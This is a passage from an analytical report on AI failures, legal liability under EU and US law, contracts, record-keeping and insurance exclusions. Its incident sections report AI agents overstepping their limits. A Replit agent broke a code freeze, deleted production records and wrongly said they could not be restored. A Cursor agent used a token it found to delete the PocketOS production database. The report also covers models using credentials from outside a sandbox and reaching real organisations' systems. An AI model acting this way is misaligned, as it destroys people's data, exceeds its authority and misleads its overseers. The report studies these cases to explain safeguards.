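People also edit what agents write. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of the Claude Code pull requests that projects accepted had been revised. The faulty line might be the agent's, an employee's correction of it, or a mixture. The shop could more easily tell which if it recorded, with each change, which tool and version it used, what the programmer asked for and who reviewed the result.

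Even a complete record might not show who caused the flaw. If the agent built its query by joining text because the shop's other pages already did so, a programmer may have made the original mistake years earlier.

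## Damage done by agents that can act

A vulnerability in the furniture shop's website does no harm until an attacker finds it, but a coding agent with access to the shop's servers could delete the customer table immediately. An attacker might cause the deletion through prompt injection, or the agent might make an ordinary mistake. Either way, the damage doesn't depend on anyone believing what the agent wrote.

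People sometimes check a false answer before they act on it, as Liang did with a campus that a chatbot invented, but a database runs any valid command from an account with permission. The loss then depends on whether the shop can undo the action. It can't take back an email sent to a stranger, but it can restore a deleted table if it has a backup, and it may recover a payment if the bank acts quickly. It can also correct a wrong price, though customers may already have ordered at it.

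### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app on Replit. Replit's agent writes software from plain-language descriptions and can also run it. Lemkin told the agent to change nothing without his permission, an instruction he called a code freeze. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. (In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), his remark about the eleven warnings follows a passage on made-up data, so they may not all have concerned the freeze.)

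The agent could still write to the live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time, a possibility SaaStr admits it had never considered. During the freeze, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent's claim was an ordinary hallucination, and the loss would have been permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

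Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed Lemkin's central claim that the agent had deleted production data, and called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). The number of warnings and the record counts come from Lemkin's side. The weakest evidence is the agent's own explanation that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty. A model that is asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, which may not be true, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) advises investigators to rely on logs and database records instead.

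The size of the loss is unclear. Heise online reports a loss of about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr describes the 100 hours as time spent building before the deletion, and the rollback presumably restored much of that work. Replit promised Lemkin compensation.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Jer Crane, the founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

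The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its rules prohibited guessing, and they prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Leung and colleagues write that it was reportedly told not to touch production, but Crane quotes no such rule.

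The agent found a token, a long password that lets a program use Railway's service, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent used it to delete the volume, or storage unit, that held the production data, which by Crane's account took nine seconds. Railway delayed deletions made on its website for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but it carried out requests sent directly by a program at once.

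Crane and Railway disagree about two important details.

- **The token.** Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project, and concedes that the process for creating a token steered people towards the broadest. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens on his list mostly limit where a token works and not what it can do, so a token for the production project might still have been able to delete the volume.
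- **The backups.** Crane says the backups sat in the same volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters.

Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so its most alarming figures are out of date. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could retrieve the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

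The disruption still caused losses. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Neither company has published a cost. PocketOS lost time and data, a first-party loss, and may also owe something to the rental companies.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, with some reason, but PocketOS also made the loss worse. It left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, yet PocketOS's latest usable backup outside the volume was three months old.

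### Instructions and limits

In both incidents the agent had instructions that should have stopped it, but its permissions let it go ahead. An instruction is only text in the context window, so it can't block a forbidden action once the model attempts it. A limit, such as an account without the required permission, makes the attempt fail with an error message.

An instruction also works only if the model recognises that it applies. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, a rule against touching production would not have helped, because the agent didn't think it was touching production. The rule about git commands didn't literally cover a storage volume either. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent thought.

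Leung and colleagues make this distinction the first part of a scoring system for AI losses. A system gets 0 out of 3 for control if its boundaries exist only in a prompt or written policy, and both incidents score 0. They also score a system by its weakest point. If the shop's refund software stopped employees from misusing the assistant but let the assistant issue any refund it calculated, the shop would get the lower score, because the limit wouldn't stop the model's own mistakes.

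Leung and colleagues treat human approval as partial evidence of control. They base this on Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent, in which users approved most of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased.

The general remedy for excessive permissions is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that fixes spelling on a shop's product pages needs to edit those pages, but it does not need the customer table or a token that can delete servers. However, somebody then has to create and maintain a separate token for each job, and the agent stops whenever a task needs additional access. A programmer who is interrupted often will be tempted to grant access to everything.

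A limit must also cover every way an agent can take an action. Railway's 48-hour delay applied to requests made through the website but not to requests from programs, which the agent used. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests. Replit's fix was to give each published app a separate production database. This protects live data but doesn't enforce a code freeze. Lemkin complained on 20 July that there was no way to enforce one, and wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

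### How often models exceed their access

Developers have begun to measure how often models use access that nobody meant to give them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to isolate a program from everything else). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

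The drop from 39% is a big improvement. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably noise, since telling two such rates apart would take tens of thousands of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes it harder to know how it would behave outside tests. The result matters beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos, because the widely available Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model.

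The testers weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the 3.1% rate measures how often the model uses a gap when there is one, not how often an agent oversteps in ordinary tasks. For its September models, Anthropic found a class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. These actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at a goal of the model's own. The PocketOS deletion looks similar, since the agent was trying to clear an obstacle to its work.

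Two sets of tests went wrong and affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

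The other set is an even clearer example of an instruction with no technical limit to enforce it. Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a model then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts where it thought the model could have reached the internet, a far lower rate than 9 in 43. The tasks and settings differed, so neither figure is a general rate. None of the four cases could have happened if the connection had been off.

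Enforced limits can fail too, because the software that enforces them has flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. A deployer is safer with several limits, such as running the agent in a sandbox and keeping useful passwords out of it.

### How small errors compound

An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a job, and a low error rate per step can become a high one for the whole job. If each step is right with probability r, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all n steps are right is

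rⁿ

With r = 0.99 and n = 100, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 200 steps it falls to about 13%. If a job doubles in length, the error rate per step has to fall by about half to keep the same chance of success.

Real agents do much better than this on some very long jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they wrote it so that a program can check every step. If that took even 1,000 steps, an agent that made an uncorrected error in 1% of steps would almost certainly have got some of them wrong. But the checking program rejects a bad step, and the model can try again.

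Suppose a check after each step catches some share of the errors, and the agent then corrects them:

| Share of errors caught | Uncorrected errors per step | Chance that 100 steps end with no error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Checking only at the end is less effective. If a final check catches 90% of bad results and never rejects a good one, and the agent starts again after each rejection, about 85% of the results that pass will be right. The agent will need 2.3 attempts on average.

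Errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult jobs, more than 37% of jobs finish without an error, but the difficult ones contain many. Checks are also less effective when they share the agent's mistake. An agent that mistakes production for staging at step 3 may check its work at step 50 and find nothing wrong. Longer jobs leave more room for an early misunderstanding to spread, and Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, while their consistency and predictability improve more slowly than their abilities.

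All these calculations are based on errors the agent can correct, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. Suppose the shop's agent makes an average of one mistake per 100-step job, and one mistake in 50 is irreversible. Even if a check after each step caught every mistake, about 2% of jobs would still do permanent damage, which is four of the 200 jobs run each month.

To reduce that number, the shop has to check actions before they take effect or make them reversible. It could hold every outgoing email for ten minutes while a separate program compares the recipient with the order. If the program stops 90% of the wrong emails, and those are the only irreversible mistakes, the four incidents a month become about one every eleven weeks. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly gives the customer two days to notice an agent's mistake.

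## Who is legally liable for each failure

When an agent deletes a database or an assistant invents a refund rule, the loss falls on the deployer, the provider, a company between them or the victim. Who pays depends on the legal ground for the claim and the contracts between the companies. It can also depend on who kept records of what the system did.

### Fault and strict liability

Most claims over chatbot errors so far have required proof of fault. A claimant who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took too little care and so caused a loss. Moffatt proved this against Air Canada, but Walters failed to prove it against OpenAI.

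Under strict liability, the manufacturer of a defective chair has to pay a customer who is injured when a leg snaps, even if its factory took every precaution. The customer still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That is harder with a language model. A cracked chair leg differs from the design, but a model that gives one wrong answer in a thousand is working as it always does, so a court has to decide whether people are entitled to expect better.

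Data protection law is somewhere in between. Under the GDPR, a claimant has to show a breach of the rules and some damage, but the company is then liable unless it proves that it was not responsible. If a planted email made the furniture shop's assistant send out customer records, the shop would have to show that its security had been appropriate, not just that an attacker was to blame.

### Claims by failure

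| Failure | Who is likely to sue whom | Usual ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Customer against deployer; client against lawyer; subject of the statement against provider | Negligent misrepresentation; professional duty; defamation | Showing that someone believed the statement and lost by it |
| Retrieval error | As for hallucination; also deployer against the seller of the search tool | Misrepresentation; breach of contract | The seller's disclaimers |
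| Prompt injection | Customer against deployer; deployer against the agent's developer | Data protection law; negligence; breach of contract | Deciding what security was reasonable |
| Privacy leakage | Person whose data leaked against deployer or provider | Data protection law | Showing damage, not only a breach |
| Insecure code | Customer against the company that runs or sells the software | Data protection law; negligence; product liability | Tracing the harm to the flaw |
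| Harmful action by an agent | Deployer against vendor; deployer's customers against deployer | Breach of contract; negligence; sometimes product liability | The deployer often granted the permissions |

The deployer appears in every row because it is usually the company the victim dealt with. An attacker is liable too, but victims rarely find one who can pay.

A professional can face two sets of consequences for the same error. A court may fine a lawyer who cites invented cases, and a client who loses the case as a result can sue the lawyer for negligence. The lawyer will have trouble recovering the money from the maker of the research tool, since checking citations is the lawyer's own duty.

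The legal ground for a claim also affects which insurance policy might pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hallucinated citation may look like professional negligence, while a poisoned document may look like a cyber intrusion or a technology error.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) extends strict liability to software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 law it replaces.

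The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as adopted, explains that software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It treats AI providers as manufacturers. A company is also a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. A shop that offers a bought-in assistant under its own brand could therefore be liable for it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most large model providers are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

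A firm that builds an AI tool only for internal use could be liable if the tool injures someone, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small firms, that businesses that use AI only internally don't become manufacturers. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT.

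Only human beings can claim, though an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the claim, and an organisation can sue on behalf of many people. The Directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work.

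If faulty software ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and watching films, she can claim for the laptop but not for any files on it that she used even partly for work. Victims also can't claim for data they can restore at no cost, for example from a backup.

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy, which victims can pursue only under other laws, so it wouldn't help with most of the best-known losses. Moffatt lost only money. PocketOS, a company, lost business data. Leaked chats fall under the GDPR. The new rules matter more when an agent wipes somebody's family photos or a vulnerability lets an attacker overheat a boiler.

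### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Suppose the furniture shop also sells in Germany, and its assistant tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need a wall bracket. The bookcase falls and injures her. The Directive covers injuries, but the shop could object that the assistant only gave her information, which the preamble does not count as a product.

This objection has a precedent under the 1985 law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have been minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

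The customer could reply that the assistant is software, and that the preamble holds a manufacturer responsible for designing a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems stronger, because the software produced the bad advice itself, whereas a newspaper only prints what a columnist wrote. But no court has yet decided this question under the new law. If the shop sells the bookcase under its own brand, she might avoid the question by suing over the bookcase, because courts consider assembly instructions when they judge whether a product is defective.

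Some defences that help companies elsewhere are weak under the Directive. Warnings helped OpenAI against Walters, but here they can't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer also owes just as much if an attacker exploited the defect, though it may owe less if the victim was careless, for example by not installing a security update.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science at the time. This defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, because the defect is already known, even though nobody can fix it. The provider would do better to argue that people can't reasonably expect a product to resist every attack.

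### Easier proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on the company's servers. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

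The court also presumes a defect if the product malfunctioned obviously or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A product that lacks legally required logging breaks such a rule. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

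A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under the preamble such modifications include changes an AI system makes by continuing to learn.

### Who has adopted the new rules

All 27 member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

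Germany has since adopted its law, published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft, and Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December. A directive doesn't by itself bind private companies, so until Austria acts, an injured customer there has to rely on existing Austrian law. Judges must interpret that law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the Directive.

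The national rules will differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may let claimants benefit from the presumptions more easily, but it is unclear whether EU law permits that.

A second EU law would have helped with some of the claims that the Directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

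Neither side's argument fits the gap well. The AI Act regulates companies, but it doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. On the other side, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, yet the Directive already covers injuries and damage to private property from faulty software. What it doesn't cover is a loss like Moffatt's. Another open issue is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a system, which the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

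### The United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability there is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether a language model is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict.

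This resembles the European distinction between software and information, and is just as hard to apply when the software writes the text. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss. A customer with Moffatt's complaint would therefore have to rely on misrepresentation, contract or consumer law in both Europe and the United States. The defamation suits by Wolf River, Starbuck and Keene may clarify when a provider is at fault for a false statement, but none has reached a final decision on that.

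Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers under federal law. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's implied argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would probably fail under that law too.

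### How contracts move the loss

If a customer wins against the shop, the shop and the provider may still dispute whether the provider should reimburse the shop. Their contract usually settles this in the provider's favour. Providers' business terms commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap the damages a business can recover, often at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. If the shop pays £500 a month and a fault in the model costs it £200,000, such a cap would limit its recovery to £6,000, or 3% of its loss.

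The main exception is copyright. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against claims that AI output infringed copyright, and to pay the resulting costs. These promises, called indemnities, come with conditions, such as leaving the provider's filters on and not trying to copy a protected work. Providers probably accept this risk because they choose the training data and can filter the output, whereas they have much less control over whether a shop keeps its returns page up to date.

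A copyright indemnity does not cover the losses of a customer who kept a chair too long, a person whose address leaked or a business whose database disappeared. The shop bears most of those losses unless it negotiates better terms.

Other companies that deal with an agent may also refuse to bear the risk. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from their AI agents.

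These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. Under the Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If a defective model makes the shop's product defective, the injured person can demand the full amount from either the shop or the provider, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other. The provider has a defence if the shop's design or instructions caused the defect. A small software supplier can have its business customers waive their right to a contribution. The Directive doesn't expressly extend this protection to large providers, so the effect of a large provider's liability cap may depend on national law.

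### Reconstructing what the system did

In any of these disputes, the companies first have to establish what went wrong. Leung and colleagues distinguish between reconstructing an event and reconstructing a state. An event might be an account deleting a table at 2 p.m., which a database log can show. The state is everything that shaped the model's behaviour at that moment, such as its instructions, its permissions and the documents it had retrieved.

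Their framework has three questions about a loss: what the system could and could not do, what it did, and whether insurance covers the result. The second is scored 1 if the logs are fragmentary, 2 if the company kept its records and can match them across systems, and 3 if an outsider could work out what happened without relying on the company's account.

The framework lists seven kinds of record. This is what each might show in the dispute over the shop's 60-day answer:

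| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Instructions and policies | Whether the shop told the assistant to answer only from the returns page |
| Prompt and retrieved text | What the customer asked, and whether the search found the current page or the old one |
| Model version and settings | Whether the provider had changed the model shortly before |
| Tool calls and permissions | Whether the assistant looked up her order |
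| Human approvals | Whether an employee checked the answer |
| Output and later actions | The exact answer, and the warehouse's refusal on day 40 |
| Loss and claim | The price of the chair, the dates and the letters |

If the search found the old page, the shop caused the error by leaving that page online and has nobody else to hold liable. If the search found the current page and the model still wrote 60, the shop has at least some basis for a complaint against its supplier.

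The customer needs much less evidence, since a screenshot of the answer may be enough. Moffatt had kept a record of the chatbot's words and won. Leung and colleagues still give the case only 1 out of 3 for evidence, because the published decision doesn't show that Air Canada produced any records of its own. They give the PocketOS and Replit deletions a 2. Good records therefore matter most in disputes between companies or with an insurer.

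A full replay is usually unnecessary, and providers' frequent model changes can make one difficult. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping a record that nobody can alter afterwards, with the model's version and settings, the full context, the tool calls and the results. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, the record should also show where each note came from. Otherwise an investigator could recover a note without learning that an attacker had planted it.

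The deployer can't collect all of this alone. The provider holds the details of its model and safety filters, and with a ready-made assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, it may also hold the prompts and logs. The shop should get the provider to agree in advance to disclose model versions, keep logs and hand over records after an incident. An insurer that pays the shop can often take over the shop's claim against the provider, but missing records or a low liability cap may make that claim worthless.

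Keeping records for a lawsuit conflicts with deleting personal data early. A customer injured by the bookcase may sue up to three years after she learns the relevant facts, long after the company has deleted a log it keeps for 30 days. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only what an investigation would need, for as long as someone could bring a claim, and replacing names with codes, with the key stored separately. Replacing names helps less with chats, where people often identify themselves in what they write.

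Nobody has yet tested the framework on a large set of real insurance claims. Leung and colleagues also warn that if insurers start rewarding high scores, companies will have a reason to keep only the records that make them look good, so they recommend outside audits.

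## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Good records also help a deployer claim on its insurance if it has a policy that covers the loss. Insurers wrote most business policies for older risks, so a language model's error may fall under one policy, several or none.

### The main policies

- General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property (Coverage A in the standard US form), and when it defames someone or commits certain similar wrongs (Coverage B).
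- Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays for clients' financial losses from negligent work, and there are separate versions for professionals and technology companies.
- Cyber insurance pays a company's own costs after a data breach or an attack on its computers, and usually also claims from people whose data leaked.
- Crime insurance pays for stolen money or goods and often for transfers that a fraudster tricks an employee into making.
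- Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when investors or regulators bring claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it.

If a customer leaves out a bookcase's wall bracket on the assistant's advice and the bookcase falls on them, the furniture shop can claim on its general liability policy. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong return deadline, the customer loses only money, which general liability doesn't normally cover. The shop would need an errors and omissions (E&O) policy for that, and a retailer may not have one. Even with one, the shop would probably have to pay for a single £300 chair itself, because policyholders normally bear the first part of each loss.

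| Failure | Policy most likely to respond | Likely point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | E&O; general liability if the falsehood injures or defames someone | Whether the assistant's answers are part of the services the policy covers |
| Retrieval error | As for hallucination; the search tool seller's technology E&O | Whether the tool failed or the deployer left an old page online |
| Prompt injection | Cyber; crime if the agent sends money | Whether the attacker gained unauthorised access |
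| Privacy leakage | Cyber | Whether a leak without an intruder counts as a breach |
| Insecure code | Cyber for the company that suffers the breach; technology E&O for the one that sold the code | Whether the loss is a security breach or a faulty product |
| Damage by an agent | Cyber for the deployer's own data; the vendor's technology E&O | Whether a mistake by an authorised agent is a covered event |

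After an attack like EchoLeak, an insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the attacker only sent an email and Copilot read the files with its own permissions. The company could reply that an outsider used unauthorised instructions to get data he had no right to see. The company's case would be stronger if the policy also covered unauthorised disclosure, however it happened. But disclosure cover wouldn't help if the planted email made an agent delete files or issue refunds.

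Leung and colleagues considered whether coverage for such attacks might move from cyber policies to the newer AI policies, some of which seem to treat the attacks as model failures. They think cyber policies will probably remain the main source of coverage, because cyber insurers have tended to cover new kinds of attack, such as ransomware.

Accidents caused by AI agents may be harder to match to a policy. If PocketOS owes its car rental customers anything for the lost bookings, a liability policy might pay them, but it wouldn't pay for the day the founder spent rebuilding reservations. Neither would a cyber policy that requires an attack, because there was no attacker. Some cyber policies also cover system failures, but the insurer and PocketOS could disagree about whether a database that carried out a valid command had failed.

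The same event can also fall under different policies depending on who makes the claim. If the shop's chats leak, a customer's claim over her data falls under the cyber policy, while an investor's claim over the directors' assurance that the assistant was secure falls under the D&O policy. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "classification risk". Insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a company could have five policies and still not be covered.

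### Silent AI exposure

Most older policies don't mention AI. AI-related losses that such a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes are called silent AI exposure. The insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for, and the policyholder may not learn whether it is covered until after the loss.

According to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), insurers had the same problem with computer attacks about twenty years ago, when they realised their standard policies might cover hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. They added exclusions and began to sell separate cyber insurance.

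In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world, and the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year. During the dispute, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers to state in their policies whether they covered cyber losses.

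Leung and colleagues think silent AI exposure is harder to resolve than silent cyber exposure. With silent cyber, the question is usually whether a cyber event caused some other loss, such as a factory shutdown. But AI might be the cause of a loss, a tool somebody used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

### Verisk's three exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are amendments that an insurer can choose to attach to a policy.

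| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury and property damage, plus defamation and the other wrongs in Coverage B |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Coverage B only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage |

The endorsements define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code (the full definition is in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of US insurance agents). A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether other systems do. To illustrate why insurers worry about AI, Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole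 production run of defective goods. That system doesn't create content, so CG 40 47 might not apply to it unless approving an item counts as a response.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which could include harm from very minor uses. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, says the exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

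Policyholders can argue for a narrower reading. As the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* explains, insurers have to write exclusions clearly, and courts interpret them narrowly in favour of cover. Suppose the furniture shop plans its deliveries with a language model, and a worker drops a wardrobe on a customer's foot. The worker might not have been in her house without the model's plan, but nothing the model wrote made him drop the wardrobe, so the insurer would have a weak case for refusing to pay. It would have a much stronger case over the bookcase, because the customer left out the bracket on the assistant's advice.

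Some insurers use even broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. It excludes claims with almost any connection to generative AI, but only if the policyholder itself used the AI.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefit plans). It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text, which lists several kinds of claim that a company might not expect to lose cover for:

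- promises that a chatbot allegedly made, which would include Moffatt's claim against Air Canada;
- failure to notice that someone else's message or document was AI-generated;
- a lack of policies or training on AI;
- statements to investors about the company's use of AI or the risks it faces from AI.

An accountant who has never used AI could therefore have no cover for being deceived by an invoice that someone else forged with AI.

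Berkley's definition of AI is also much wider than Verisk's. It closely follows the OECD's, which counts a system as AI if it infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. An ordinary spam filter would probably qualify. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether the policyholder, or even the insurer, can know which of a company's automated systems fit such a definition. This is a serious practical problem because software suppliers can add AI to a product in a routine update.

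### How widely insurers have adopted exclusions

Insurers had filed generative AI exclusions in 49 states and Washington, D.C. by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records, of which 2,369 were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February.

These are counts of filings, not of policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, and the total averages only about 82 per jurisdiction. The headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) is misleading because the 2,369 records the article cites don't show how many customers have the exclusion.

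Insurers often file forms just to have them available, and may then attach them only to riskier accounts, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The broker Gallagher wrote in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 was "beginning to appear" on general liability policies. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

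The filings are a better guide to what insurers want to be able to do. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed Verisk's forms or their own. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that about 40% of the AI exclusions filed early in the year were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of another policy. Suppose the customer under the bookcase wins $3 million and the shop's main policy pays up to $1 million. If only the excess policy has an AI exclusion, the shop could have to pay the other $2 million itself.

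Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions, though published approval rates differ. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* applies that figure only to requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved about 41% and rejected less than 1%. Both rates could be right if many of the filings in Insuraviews' larger set were still pending. When regulators did reject an exclusion, their reasons included vague definitions and overly broad wording.

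### Why insurers exclude AI, and the objections

Insurers say that AI systems are opaque and have little loss history, and that one fault can cause many losses at once. A single bad setting in Lyons's vision system could cause thousands of identical claims. Lam argues that insurers must be able to exclude a risk they haven't charged for, because otherwise they might refuse to insure the business at all.

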